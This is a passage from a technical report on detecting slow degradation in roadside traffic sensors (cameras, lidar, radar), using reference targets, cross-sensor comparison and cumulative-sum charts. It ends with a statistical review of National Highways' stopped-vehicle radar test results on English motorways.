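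Weather complicates comparisons with a sensor's past performance. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that rain, fog and snow shorten a lidar's range, weaken its returns and add spurious points, so the operator has to compare dry days with dry days. Some changes are permanent. *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* reports that years of ultraviolet light alter the chemistry of a lidar's cover. Inside the device, laser diodes can lose power, detectors can lose sensitivity and timing circuits can begin to drop frames, according to Possenti and colleagues. A self-test can easily count dropped frames, but it can detect a weakening laser only if the device measures its own light output.

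When a camera's pole or bracket moves, the image stays as sharp as before, but the positions calculated from it can be wrong. For example, some software works out positions by projecting the image onto the road. If a camera mounted 6 metres up turns sideways by half a degree, the software places an object 50 metres away 0.44 metres to one side. If the camera tilts down by half a degree, the software places the same object about 4 metres too far away. A tilt sensor that measures the direction of gravity can detect the downward tilt but not the sideways turn.

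Sideways rotation of the camera can still make detection much less accurate. In *RECO*, Du, He and Lu (2026) tested detectors that estimate 3D positions from a single roadside camera. They trained each detector with small random errors in the camera's direction, then added a constant sideways rotation, presumably in degrees. For the existing detector BEVHeight, average precision on cars fell from 67.6 with no constant rotation to between 51 and 57 with a rotation of 1, and to between 10 and 18 with a rotation of 2. The score counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half, so the detector may still have found many of these cars but put them in the wrong place. A warning sign might still work with that error, but it could cause a depot van to steer into somebody.

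RECO estimates the camera's movement and corrects for it. Its precision stayed at about 70 with a rotation of 1 but fell to between 44 and 49 with a rotation of 2. Automatic correction can therefore hide a loosening bracket until the movement is too large to correct. Operators should log the estimated movement and inspect the bracket if the estimate keeps growing.

Some camera movement is normal. *The Global Meteor Network* (2021) describes fixed outdoor cameras whose direction drifted by several arc minutes within hours, probably because of thermal expansion. A drift of five arc minutes shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by only 7 centimetres, which would affect few road uses.

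New foliage and new kinds of traffic can degrade performance without any fault in the device. If a tree grows across the view of the far kerb, the image stays sharp even though the kerb is hidden. Many systems also update their background model automatically, so the tree gradually becomes part of the background. The operator therefore needs a fixed baseline from the day the system entered service as well as the updating one. New vehicle types are a harder problem, because the network can fail to recognise a cargo bicycle even when the image, geometry and electronics all match the baseline.

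### Known targets

One way to test a sensor is to have it detect a fixed target whose appearance never changes. Rail Engineer's *Obstacle detection for level crossings* describes reflectors at the boundaries of a crossing that return a reference echo to the radar. The signal passes through the transmitter, antenna, cover and receiver, so a fault in any of them can weaken the echo. A bent reflector or a van in front of it can also make the echo disappear. The radar cannot always distinguish these causes, but each is a reason not to report the crossing clear.

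The alarm has to depend on the strength of the reflector's echo as well as its presence. Suppose that echo is 100 times the minimum the radar can detect, and the echo from a child lying on the crossing is only twice the minimum. A dirty cover that removes 60% of the signal leaves the reflector at 40 times the minimum and the child at 0.8 times, too weak to detect. An alarm set to trigger at a 20% loss would sound while the child was still detectable.

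An early Italian level-crossing system used microwave beams and treated a weakened beam as a possible obstacle. Rail Engineer reports that it met SIL 4 but was so sensitive to temperature, rain and condensation that its availability was low. Dirt weakens the beam just as an obstacle does, so a beam system is more likely to raise false alarms as it degrades. A camera, lidar or echo-based radar without a reference target is more likely to miss real obstacles, because a weak signal looks like an empty road.

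Landmarks in an image can reveal faults in a camera. For each image that contains a meteor, the meteor network compares the stars with their catalogued positions and uses the difference to correct the camera's direction. A road camera could do the same with sign posts and the corners of buildings. If its image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, half a degree of rotation moves a landmark by about 16 pixels, which software can measure easily. A loss of contrast around the landmark would indicate dirt or condensation, though at night the landmark needs to be lit.

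Ordinary traffic can also act as a target, because most vehicles stay in their lanes. *LACI* (2019), a method for calibrating roadside laser scanners and stereo cameras, used this to look for systematic errors. The system plotted about 12,500 positions detected over 45 minutes on a map, and they matched the paths the team expected vehicles to follow. If an operator repeated the plot every month, a camera that had turned would make the lanes appear to shift sideways, and a tree growing into view would leave a gap in the traffic.

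A known target tests only the parts of the system that its signal passes through. A reflector cannot show whether a neural network recognises a wheelchair, and landmarks at the edges of an image do not reveal a patch of dirt in the middle. An operator can find such gaps by adding artificial faults to recordings from the site and checking which ones trigger an alarm. Possenti and colleagues have published software for this, with 94 kinds of fault at four levels of severity. It was designed for vehicle sensors, so an operator would need to check that its artificial dirt resembles the dirt that collects on pole-mounted sensors.

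### Comparing overlapping sensors

Anowar proposes a junction design in which at least two types of sensor cover every pedestrian and cyclist. The system can then compare the sensors, provided it keeps each one's results from before fusion. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can hide a sensor's degradation without identifying the faulty sensor. If a camera slowly fails while a lidar covering the same area still works well, the fused list of objects may hardly change until the lidar fails too.

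In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) built a function monitor that makes this comparison on a vehicle. It receives one list of objects from a camera and another from a lidar, and discards everything outside a safety zone that depends on the vehicle's speed and steering. It then compares the class, distance, width and height of the remaining objects. If an object stays unmatched beyond a time limit, the monitor reports that the lists are inconsistent. The time limit allows for the sensors' different frame rates, but it also delays the alarm.

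The team tested the monitor on a stationary model car at one-eighth scale, with a wooden dummy as the pedestrian:

- With the dummy outside the safety zone, only the lidar detected it, and the monitor reported that the lists were consistent.
- With the dummy inside the zone, again only the lidar detected it, and the monitor reported an inconsistency.
- With a model traffic light inside the zone, both sensors detected it, and the monitor reported that the lists were consistent.

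These were the intended results, but three static trials show only that the logic works. Both lists also came from the same kind of detector, YOLO Nano, and the distances appear to have come from a single lidar camera. More importantly, the monitor treats two empty lists as consistent, so it raises no alarm if both sensors miss a person.

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) moved the function monitor to a full-size Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. The team put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera's network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar's network did not assign it to any vehicle class. When the box entered the safety zone, the monitor reported an inconsistency and triggered an emergency stop. The design calls for a majority vote among several networks, but the test used only two, so there was no majority when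 they disagreed. Stopping was correct whichever network was right, because the box was in the way.

The same system includes an anomaly monitor, which checks for scenes unlike the training data. It raised an alarm when a person lay in the road, and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception network with the recorded scene, the network recognised the person in a second trial and the monitor raised no alarm. This is useful evidence that the recording and retraining steps work, but a network that has learned one scene may not recognise a different person lying somewhere else. The evaluation was qualitative, without miss or false-alarm rates, and the team had not yet tested the planned switch to a simpler fallback detector.

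Both monitors react to individual events. To find slow degradation, an operator would track how often two sensors disagree over days or weeks. Suppose the disagreement rate for pedestrians rises from 2% to 6%. At a crossing with 420 users a day, like the one near Citi Field, disagreements would rise from about eight a day to 25, which should be clear within days. At a crossing with 20 users a day, they would rise from about three a week to eight, which could take several weeks to distinguish from chance.

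Sorting the disagreements helps isolate the fault. If most of the new disagreements are pedestrians that only the lidar detected, either the camera has started to miss people or the lidar has started to detect people who aren't there. A short sample of video will usually show which.

### Connected vehicles as moving references

A connected car that broadcasts its position can act as a moving test target for roadside sensors. Researchers have mainly used such cars for calibration. *Automated Automotive Radar Calibration With Intelligent Vehicles* (2023) works out a roadside radar's position and direction from cars whose location, orientation and size are known, and *Automated Static Camera Calibration with Intelligent Vehicles* (2023) does the same for cameras. Neither method requires closing the road and setting up test targets.

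The precision of a calibration method limits how small a sensor movement it can detect. When the *LACI* team repeated its calibration, the results for four laser scanners differed by at most 0.15 degrees and 13 centimetres, but those for a stereo camera differed by up to 0.48 degrees and 57 centimetres. *MamV2XCalib* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2025) matches a roadside camera's image with the lidar scans of a passing car. Its average error was 0.63 degrees on a dataset where the camera started up to 20 degrees out of position, and 0.27 degrees on another where it started up to 5 degrees out. A single estimate with an error of 0.6 degrees cannot confirm that a camera has slipped by half a degree. Averaging over many cars would help if the errors were random, but not if the method were always wrong in the same direction at that site.

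Connected vehicles can also test whether a sensor detects things at all. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues (2024) propose a check based on two standard services. Vehicles and roadside units use the Collective Perception Service to broadcast lists of the objects they detect, and connected road users report their positions through the Location Service. Where several fields of view overlap, a monitor combines these reports into a common model of the scene and compares each vehicle's list with it. If a vehicle's list lacks an object that is in the common model, the vehicle probably missed it. If only one vehicle reports an object, the detection is probably false. The proposal is a concept that the team planned to test in a simulator.

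The proposal uses roadside sensors as part of the reference for checking vehicles. To use vehicle reports to check a roadside sensor instead, an operator must exclude that sensor's own reports from the common model, otherwise the sensor would be checked partly against its own data. The operator must also exclude any object that a vehicle reports only because the roadside unit broadcast it. The best evidence is a vehicle's report of its own position, because it doesn't depend on the vehicle detecting other road users.

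Castelino and colleagues note that messages arrive with different delays, which can cause the monitor to match the wrong objects. This is one of the proposal's main difficulties, but it almost disappears when the aim is to find slow degradation. Matching the messages later would reduce these errors. That would be too late to protect a moving vehicle, but an operator looking for a fault that develops over weeks can do it overnight.

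The remaining difficulty is that the reference is biased, because equipped vehicles are likely to be newer cars and they travel in traffic lanes. A roadside unit could detect all 500 equipped cars that pass in a day and still miss every child on the crossing. Cars can report the pedestrians they detect, but if dark clothing causes both the car's camera and the roadside camera to miss a pedestrian, that person will be missing from the reference. Phones could report some pedestrians' positions, but only for people who carry one and have joined the service. The check is therefore good evidence of whether the sensor still detects cars, but weaker evidence of whether it detects other road users.

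### A chart for small, lasting drops

Many roads already have induction loops, coils of wire in the road surface that detect metal, which can serve as a reference for vehicle counts. Suppose the daily ratio of a camera's count to that of the loop beneath its view is normally about 1.00, and dirt then lowers it to 0.97. If ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 0.02, a single reading of 0.97 is unremarkable. An alarm set to go off below 0.98 would do so on about 16% of normal days.

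A cumulative-sum chart adds up small shortfalls until they become convincing. With x as the day's ratio, the operator calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 0.99 − xₜ)

and investigates when S reaches 0.10. While the ratio stays at 1.00, each day would subtract 0.01, so the sum stays at zero. When the ratio drops to 0.97, each day adds 0.02. The sum goes from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and reaches 0.10 on the fifth day.

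Real ratios vary, so the alarm may come earlier or later. If the variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 and independent from day to day, a standard approximation predicts that detecting the drop would take just under six days on average. Each camera would also give a false alarm about every 940 days, so an operator with 100 cameras would have one about every nine days. Raising the limit above 0.10 would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay.

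A gradual decline takes longer to detect. If dirt lowers the ratio by 0.0005 a day and there is no other variation, the ratio reaches 0.99 on day 20 and the alarm comes on day 40, when the ratio is 0.98. On a busy road, the camera will have missed thousands of vehicles by then, though only 1% of the total.

The daily ratio can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 2% of traffic passes at dusk, and low sun on a scratched cover makes the camera miss a fifth of it. The ratio for the whole day falls only to 0.996, which is above the chart's 0.99. A separate chart for dusk would show a ratio of 0.80 and give an alarm on the first day. Operators can keep charts for each lane and part of the day, but every extra chart adds false alarms, and each has smaller, more variable counts.

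Misses and double counts can cancel out in the daily totals, so the operator should also compare the times of individual passages.

The loop's detection rate can also change. Rail Engineer notes that more road vehicles now use aluminium and composites, which induce less current in a loop than steel does, and that loops have had trouble detecting lorries that ride high off the ground. If the loop begins to miss 3% of vehicles while the camera loses 3%, the ratio of their counts stays at 1.00. Even a loop that works well does not detect pedestrians.

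### Causes that affect both sensors

Comparing two sensors reveals a fault when one fails and the other does not. Suppose two sensors cover a crossing and each misses 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of cases. If a tenth of each sensor's misses instead come from a shared cause, such as fog, both miss the same person for that reason in 0.1% of cases. Each sensor's other misses, 0.9% of cases, coincide by chance in 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%, of cases. The total is about 0.11%, nearly 11 times the figure for independent sensors.

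At 420 pedestrians a day, this is the difference between a double miss every 24 days and about one every two days. A third sensor vulnerable to the same fog would remove most of the chance coincidences but would not reduce the 0.1%.

The disagreement log would not reveal the problem. For 10,000 pedestrians, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Independent misses | A tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
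| Missed by one sensor only | 198 | 178 |
| Missed by both | 1 | 11 |

The operator can count only the first row, where the pair with the shared cause looks better. A falling disagreement rate can mean that both sensors have improved or that they have started to fail together.

Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes in the design. As a starting point, *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023) lists 136 hazards for cameras and lidars used together. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) recorded one such hazard on the road. Water thrown up by a vehicle ahead stuck to the sensors or the windscreen, reduced contrast in the camera image and produced clutter in the lidar data. Even an active cleaning system could not keep the view clear at close range, although one lidar that rotated as a whole flung the drops off. The radar detected the vehicle throughout,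 so a camera paired with a radar handles spray better than a camera paired with a lidar, although radar is worse at detecting pedestrians.

Fixed installations add their own shared causes of faults. Two sensors on one pole turn together when the pole turns, so the positions they report still match even though both are wrong. They may also share a power supply, and a crew that cleans one badly will probably clean the other badly on the same visit. Putting the second sensor on a different pole removes some of these causes and gives it a different view past parked vans and trees.

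### How quickly each change can come to light

The likely time to detection depends on the check as much as on the fault. These are estimates for the designs and examples above.

| Change | Suitable check | Likely time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Dead sensor or cut cable | Self-test or missing data | Seconds |
| Blocked radar | Reflector echo | Seconds to minutes |
| Camera turned by a degree | Fixed landmarks | Minutes, if they are visible |
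| 3% fewer vehicles detected | Cumulative-sum chart | About a week |
| Slow build-up of dirt | Cumulative-sum chart | About six weeks |
| One sensor missing more pedestrians | Disagreement rate | Days at a busy crossing, weeks at a quiet one |
| New tree or building | Map of detected positions | Days to a season |
| Road users that every sensor misses | Staged crossings or independent observation | The next test |

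The last of these changes leaves all the automatic references in agreement. The roadside camera, the roadside lidar and the passing cars may all miss cargo bicycles because, like a network and its monitor, they can share gaps in their training data. Meanwhile, the reflector echo stays strong, the landmarks stay in place and the vehicle counts match. Careless recalibration can hide an error in a similar way. If a crew aligns a new lidar with a camera that has already slipped, the two will from then on agree with each other and with any new landmark positions recorded that day.

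The operator needs ground truth from a source other than the installed sensors to find these errors. Surveyed positions can reveal the bad alignment, and staged crossings with cargo bicycles, wheelchairs and people in dark clothing can reveal gaps in recognition. The interval between tests determines how long a fault can last. If tests are six months apart, a fault that starts at a random time lasts three months on average before the next test. At 420 people a day, that is about 38,000 crossings.

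## Stopped-vehicle detection on English motorways, measured in service

England's motorways provide the fullest public record of an operator testing roadside perception against independent ground truth. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs the country's motorways and major A-roads, uses roadside radar to detect stopped vehicles. Once a year it compares a day of radar alerts with recorded video. The Office of Rail and Road, which oversees the company, reported the results four times between December 2022 and March 2026.

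The radar covers "all lane running" motorways, where the former hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane. Drivers in trouble who cannot reach an emergency area may stop in a live lane, in front of traffic travelling at 70 mph. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, a safety analysis between 2010 and 2012 identified this extra risk at off-peak times. Trials on the M62 and M25 followed, and IBI Group's *Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring* (2016) examined whether roadside detection would improve safety enough to justify installing it more widely. By September 2022, six months ahead of schedule, the company had radar on all its existing all lane running motorways. The regulator noted that this pace had left little opportunity to apply lessons from one site to the next.

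### From radar alert to closed lane

The detector is a scanning radar, not a camera with a neural network. It tracks moving vehicles and sends an alert if one stops in a traffic lane or an emergency area. The Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023) describes what happens after an alert.

1. The control room's traffic management system shows the alert to an operator. If the vehicle is in a live lane, the system also sets two message signs upstream to "report of obstruction" without waiting for the operator.
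2. The operator turns a camera towards the location and checks whether a vehicle is there.
3. If it is blocking a lane, the operator closes that lane with a red X on the overhead signals.
4. The control room sends a traffic officer to the vehicle if necessary.

Another system, MIDAS, measures traffic speed with loops in the road or radar beside it. When traffic slows to 40 mph or less, MIDAS suppresses stopped-vehicle alerts, because a queue could otherwise overwhelm the operators with them.

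A correct detection can still fail to produce a warning. The Office of Rail and Road compared 1,719 alarms with the message-sign logs and found that the signs had changed in 97.1% of cases. From April to August 2022, operators classified fewer than 70% of alerts within 90 seconds, against a requirement of 95%. The Office of Rail and Road considered this delay less critical than the radar's performance, reasoning that it did not directly affect the safety improvement. That is only partly convincing, because the signs can warn drivers automatically but only the operator can close the lane. If a lane carried 600 vehicles an hour, 15 would reach the obstruction in 90 seconds.

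### Targets and results

The company set three main targets. The radar should detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles, fewer than 15% of its alerts should be false, and an alert should come within 20 seconds of the vehicle stopping. The company told the regulator that these figures partly reflected what the technology of the time could achieve, and that a higher detection rate would have meant slower detection. The 80% target was therefore not based purely on a tolerable collision rate, whereas a target under IEC 61508 would be.

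Each test covers 24 hours on one scheme, a stretch of motorway that the company upgraded as a single project. Reviewers look through the recorded video for stopped vehicles and check whether the radar sent an alert for each. They also check the alerts against the video to find false ones.

| Report | Schemes tested | Stops checked | Detection rate | False discovery rate | Average time to detect |
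|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 17 | Not given | 67.5% | 74.8% | 47.6 s |
| December 2023 | 21 | 564 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 s |
| March 2025 | 12 | 476 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 s |
| March 2026 | 25 | 926 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 s |

The Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2025) covers only 12 schemes because National Highways had switched off the radar on many others while it built more emergency areas.

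In the first round, the radar missed about a third of stopped vehicles, and three-quarters of its alerts were false. Yet its monthly availability over the summer of 2022 was between 97.3% and 99.3%, and met the 98% target in four months out of five. Anyone judging the system by availability alone would have thought it was working well.

### The change of method in 2023

The large improvement between the first two reports is hard to interpret because the company changed both the radar software and the scoring method. It tried the new software on parts of the M20, M1 and M6 before installing it elsewhere. The Office of Rail and Road's *ORR welcomes smart motorway technology improvements* gave detection rates of 91% to 97% in these pilots, with 1% to 10% of alerts false, but advised caution because the scoring method had changed. Highways Magazine's *National Highways recalculates smart motorway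 tech performance* noted that the company had not explained what the software fix involved. The regulator's second assessment later described the fix as an improvement to the radar's performance and a filter for repeated alerts from vehicles in queues.

The new scoring method left out alerts from outside the area the radar was meant to cover, such as short pieces of hard shoulder. It also left out "unverified" alerts, for which the recorded video could not establish everything the test measured. The Office of Rail and Road put these at 3,286 of 3,850 alerts, or 85%.

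Most alerts that went unverified probably did so because the nearest camera was pointing elsewhere when the vehicle stopped. By the time an operator had turned it, the stop had already begun, so reviewers could not measure the detection time from the recording. Sometimes the camera showed a vehicle just driving away, which was not unusual because more than half of the verified stops on the M20 lasted less than 135 seconds. At other times it showed an empty road, and either the alert was false or the vehicle had already left.

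The company used only the cases in which it was certain whether an alert was correct. If it had counted an alert as correct whenever the camera found a vehicle, it would also have had to count an alert as false whenever the camera showed an empty road, which would sometimes have been wrong. The 2022 results assumed the worst case for anything that reviewers could not verify, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

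The regulator asked the company to show that the improvement came from the software and not from the scoring. The company took data from the pilot schemes before and after the software change and scored both sets with both methods. All three measures improved under either method. This comparison is sensible because it holds the scoring constant while the software changes. But the regulator's report gives no figures from it, and the company did not repeat it at the other schemes because of the time and resources required. There is good evidence that the software helped, but no public figure for how much of the rise from 67.5% to 89% it accounts for.

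The regulator's staff also visited a control room and saw far fewer false alerts than a year earlier. In 2024 the company commissioned an independent review, which called the method "capable and statistically meaningful" but identified possible improvements, including automation and longer tests at schemes where few vehicles stop.

### What the excluded alerts could change

The published count of 3,286 unverified alerts out of 3,850, or 85%, appears to be too high. It leaves 564 alerts, which is also the number of stopped-vehicle events given in the annex to the second assessment. But the radar failed to detect 62 of those events, so they cannot all correspond to verified alerts. The false discovery rate in the same annex is based on 1,299 alerts, of which 78 were false. If those 1,299 are the alerts that reviewers could check, 2,551 were unverified, or 66% of the total. The regulator calculates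 unverified alerts this way in its later reports, and a follow-up of five of the 2023 schemes gives a similar share, 67%.

On these numbers, the false discovery rate for 2023 was between 2%, if every unverified alert was correct, and 68%, if every one was false. It missed the 15% target if more than about a fifth of the unverified alerts were false. The upper limit is not far below the 74.8% reported in 2022, so if that figure also treated every unverified alert as false, the scoring could explain most of the apparent improvement. The pilot comparison and the control-room visit make this unlikely, but neither provides a national figure.

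Data in the Office of Rail and Road's 2025 report narrow the possible range of the false discovery rate in the 2024 tests. Of 2,180 alerts, 1,352 were unverified. Reviewers linked 378 of these to a stopped vehicle, which left 974 unresolved. Another 49 alerts were definitely false, so the false discovery rate was between 2% and 47%, depending on how many of the unresolved alerts were false. The published figure of 6% may well be close to the truth, but the radar would have missed its target if more than about 29% of the unresolved alerts were false. The problem continued in the 2025 tests, where 2,092 of 3,129 alerts at 19 of the schemes were unverified.

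The detection rate depends much less on these alerts, because a vehicle that the radar misses completely produces no alert, so leaving out alerts does not remove misses from the count. A fair sample of stops mainly requires that the camera's direction before a stop is unrelated to whether the radar will detect it. That seems a reasonable assumption, although the sample leaves out places that the cameras rarely watch.

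The company also went back to the unverified events and found enough evidence to assess some of them. The radar had detected 78 of 84 from the 2023 tests (93%) and 69 of 73 from the 2024 tests (95%), compared with 86% of the verified events at the same schemes. This gave the regulator more confidence that the results were representative. However, operators often turn a camera towards a vehicle because the radar has detected it, so this evidence is weaker than it appears. A vehicle that the radar missed while no camera was pointed at it would appear in neither group.

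The regulator was also concerned that only 112 of the stops in 2023, about a fifth, were in live lanes, where a missed vehicle is most dangerous. The company replied that the detection rate was 89% in both live lanes and emergency areas. With 112 stops, the 95% confidence interval for the live-lane rate is about 82% to 94%, so the reply is reasonably convincing for the country as a whole. The national rate does not establish the rate for any single scheme, which may have only a handful of live-lane stops in a day.

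### Vehicles detected in time

In the 2025 tests, the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles and missed the other 140. The Office of Rail and Road reports that 88% of the 786 detections came within 20 seconds. The radar therefore detected about 692 vehicles, or 75% of the 926, within 20 seconds, and about 94 after more than 20 seconds.

None of the three headline figures shows this. Under the technical specification, the time to detect "shall not exceed 20 seconds", but the company judges itself on the average time, in which quick detections offset slow ones and missed vehicles do not count. Since 2023 the regulator has asked for the percentage of detections made within 20 seconds, which is a better measure but still leaves out missed vehicles.

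The same calculation gives 82% detected in time for the 2023 tests and 78% for the 2024 tests. The radar met all three national targets in each of the three years, while the share of vehicles it detected in time fell by about seven percentage points. If stops are independent, a fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall deserves an explanation, but it does not prove that the radar is getting worse, because the company tested a different set of schemes each year.

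On the M1 between junctions 32 and 35a, the radar detected 13 of 16 vehicles, in an average of 47.5 seconds. Ten of the detections took no more than 20 seconds, so the other three must have averaged at least 139 seconds. In its summary, the regulator describes every missed target in 2025 as close to the required level, but this average was not.

### Twenty-two out of twenty-nine

The national detection rate for 2025 is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 87%. Results for individual schemes are much less certain. On one part of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, the radar detected 22 of 29 stopped vehicles, or 76%. The 95% interval contains every true detection rate p that satisfies

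|22/29 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/29).

The square root is the standard deviation of the result of a 29-vehicle test if the true rate were p. Solving for p gives a range of roughly 58% to 88%, so the radar there could be well above its 80% target or missing two vehicles in five. If its true rate were exactly 80%, the expected result would be about 23 detections, give or take two, so 22 would be an ordinary result.

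This scheme has now missed the target three years in a row, though, which is harder to dismiss. Adding the 2024 result of 18 out of 26 gives 40 out of 55, or 73%, with an interval of about 60% to 83%, which only just includes 80%. The company attributed the first two results to different faults in individual devices and said it had repaired them. That may be right, but a fault on the test day still affects the service drivers receive. If tests on one day a year keep finding faults, there are probably faults on many other days too.

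To estimate a detection rate of about 85% to within five percentage points, a scheme needs roughly 200 stops, which would take a week at 29 stops a day. Reviewing a week of video from every camera by hand would take a lot of work. The company has been testing AI software that finds stopped vehicles in recorded video, and in 2023 it reported results comparable with manual review. Trials on M6 footage were also successful, but in 2025 the company was still investigating how to use video analytics to extend the tests beyond 24 hours.

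Automated review would also need checking, because vehicles missed by both the software and the radar would not be counted, making the measured detection rate too high. Reviewers could watch a random sample of the footage to estimate how many stops the software had missed.

Longer tests also need to cover different conditions. The 2023 tests ran between June and October, so they provide little evidence about snow or winter fog. Testing for a full week in July would narrow the interval only for July conditions.

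### How the miss rate compares with SIL 1

The radar missed 15% of stopped vehicles in 2025, while SIL 1, the least strict safety integrity level, permits failure on at most 10% of demands. Counting late detections as failures raises the radar's figure to 25%. The comparison is rough because the SIL 1 limit applies where demands are rare, and each scheme averaged 37 stops a day.

The hourly limit is more appropriate and much stricter. The 140 misses in 25 scheme-days equal one every 4.3 hours per scheme. If a fifth were in live lanes, as in the 2023 sample, each scheme would have a live-lane miss about every 21 hours. Even if only one in a thousand of those were dangerous, there would be a dangerous miss about every 21,000 hours, nearly five times the SIL 1 limit of one every 100,000 hours.

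The regulator's reports do not mention a SIL requirement, so none of this means that the company is breaking one. National Highways' chief executive maintains that these motorways operate safely without stopped-vehicle detection and that the detection reduces the risk further (Harris, 2022, *Our response to the Office of Rail and Road first annual assessment*). On that view, a missed vehicle leaves nobody worse off than they would be without the system, as with Bellevue's walk extension.

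The argument holds only while nothing else depends on the radar. If the company used it to justify fewer patrols or less camera monitoring, people in a vehicle the radar missed would be worse off than before, and the company would need a stronger case for the radar's reliability. Drivers could also come to rely on it without anyone deciding they should. Someone who has often seen "report of obstruction" may take a blank sign to mean the road ahead is clear.

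### Availability, faults and hidden stretches of road

The radar's average availability in 2025 was 98.7%, slightly above its target. According to the Office of Rail and Road's 2023 report, the company recorded 2,331 radar faults and resolved 65.4% of them within the required 48 hours. The average fault lasted 5.3 days. The company said it deals with safety-related faults first. Even so, one location can have reduced protection for several days while average availability across the network remains high.

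The later stages of the system were less available than the radar. Message signs on all-lane-running motorways were available only about 91% of the time in 2025. Using two signs for each alert should help considerably, because if each is out of action 9% of the time and they fail independently, both will be out together only 0.8% of the time. In the earlier log check, however, the signs failed to change after 2.9% of alarms. Some may already have been showing a higher-priority message, but two signs can also fail together if they share a power supply or a communication link.

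Outages in 2025 show how much equipment a single cause can disable. In June, an unplanned power cut lasting almost 34 hours affected the stopped-vehicle radar, MIDAS traffic detectors, signs and signals, and cameras along about 1.3 kilometres of the M25 between junctions 24 and 25. Because the radar's usual backups were also affected, the company had to rely on lower speed limits and patrols. In April, a system failure affected every camera on the national network outside two tunnels for up to three and a half hours. A radar alert could still have reached a control room, but the operator would have had no picture to check it against.

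The Office of Rail and Road counted 280 outages on all lane running motorways in 2025, of which 207 were power cuts. Not every outage affects roadside equipment, and until recently National Highways had to investigate each one to find out whether it had. The company has improved its records and is moving sites to metered electricity supplies, for which the electricity network operator must give notice of work that will interrupt the power. The share of power cuts that were planned rose from 29% to 44% in a year.

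Availability figures do not show when vegetation blocks the view of a radar that is otherwise working normally. The company requires radar coverage of at least 95% of the lanes and emergency areas, and it checks this with computer models and site surveys when it designs a scheme. In 2023, the regulator found that nothing would alert staff if vegetation later blocked a radar's view. The company began work on a check in 2024 but had not finished it by the March 2026 report.

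The annual test is unlikely to reveal a gap in detection coverage. If vegetation hides 1% of the running lanes on a scheme, and six vehicles stop at random places in live lanes on the test day, the chance that any of them stops in the hidden part is about 6%. Even then, a camera would have to capture the stop, and the test would record one extra miss with nothing to distinguish it from the others. Regularly mapping the positions of detected vehicles would probably reveal the gap much sooner.

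### The estimated reduction in risk

National Highways estimated in February 2022 that radar would reduce the risk associated with a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8% if it met its performance targets. The estimate does not cover the overall risk of motorway driving. Tests reported ten months later found that the radar fell short of all three main targets.

The regulator asked whether a higher detection rate would reduce the risk further. The company's analysis already included a case with 85% detection, which gave a risk reduction of 53.1%, compared with 51.8% at 80% detection. If the benefit were proportional to the detection rate, the extra five points of detection would have added about three points of risk reduction instead of 1.3, and perfect detection would give a reduction of about 65%. The regulator's report does not explain why the gain was so small, but part of the reason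 is probably that a detected vehicle is still exposed until the signs change, and some drivers will already have passed the signs or will ignore them.

The company's figure is even lower than that. The 85% case used operating data from early installations on the M3 and M20, which may have been less favourable than the original assumptions in other ways. The radar may also have been slow to find the extra vehicles it detected, or an operator or MIDAS might soon have noticed them anyway.

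Later estimates suggest that the detection rate is not the only important input. The Office of Rail and Road reports that the company repeated the calculation with test results and got a reduction of 60.5% for 2023 and 57.8% for 2024. The radar's detection rate in 2024 was 86%, almost the same as in the case that gave 53.1%, so most of the difference must have another cause. Faster detection is a likely one, since the average was about 13 seconds against a target of 20. If so, the slower average of 16.2 seconds in 2025 matters, although it also met the target.

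These percentages all come from a model. The regulator found its logic and assumptions reasonable, but in 2023 it was still unclear how the company planned to validate them. Comparing collisions with and without the radar would be a more direct test, but such collisions are rare and many other things on these roads have changed.

### Whether the roads are safe

How well the radar performs and how safe the road is are separate questions. Harris cites data from 2016 to 2020 showing that smart motorways, the wider group that includes all lane running ones, were England's safest roads for fatal and serious casualties. But the company did not finish installing the radar until 2022, so that record is largely evidence about the roads without it.

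The company's own 2023 comparison, which the Office of Rail and Road summarises, found that no type of motorway was best on every safety measure. Collisions with a vehicle stopped in a live lane were more likely on motorways without a permanent hard shoulder. These findings can help decide whether to remove a hard shoulder, but they do not measure the radar's effect.

Casualty totals for the whole network are an even weaker measure of the radar's performance. In 2024, 1,931 people were killed or seriously injured on National Highways' roads, 1% more than the year before, while traffic also grew by 1%. Smart motorways make up less than a tenth of the network's length, and only some of them have the radar, so a large change in its performance could easily go unnoticed in that total.

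The recorded number of vehicles stopping in live lanes depends partly on the detector, so it may not be a better measure. Recorded stops rose in the second half of 2025 and exceeded their level before the latest roadworks. The company suggested better monitoring as one possible reason. If the radar were the only source of these records, raising its detection rate from 70% to 85% would increase recorded stops by about a fifth, even if drivers stopped no more often than before.

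The company also finished building 151 extra emergency areas in March 2025, which should reduce live-lane stops whether or not the radar works. An earlier study of ten new emergency areas on the M25 was inconclusive, partly because it covered a small area and the pandemic had changed traffic patterns. The Office of Rail and Road does not expect firm conclusions about the wider programme of safety measures before 2028.

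## What operating records can prove statistically

The motorway radar missed stopped vehicles so often that a day of video was enough to estimate its miss rate. A detector that performs a safety function should fail so rarely that a year's log may contain no dangerous failures. Such a log limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but does not show that the rate is zero.

### The limit after a failure-free period

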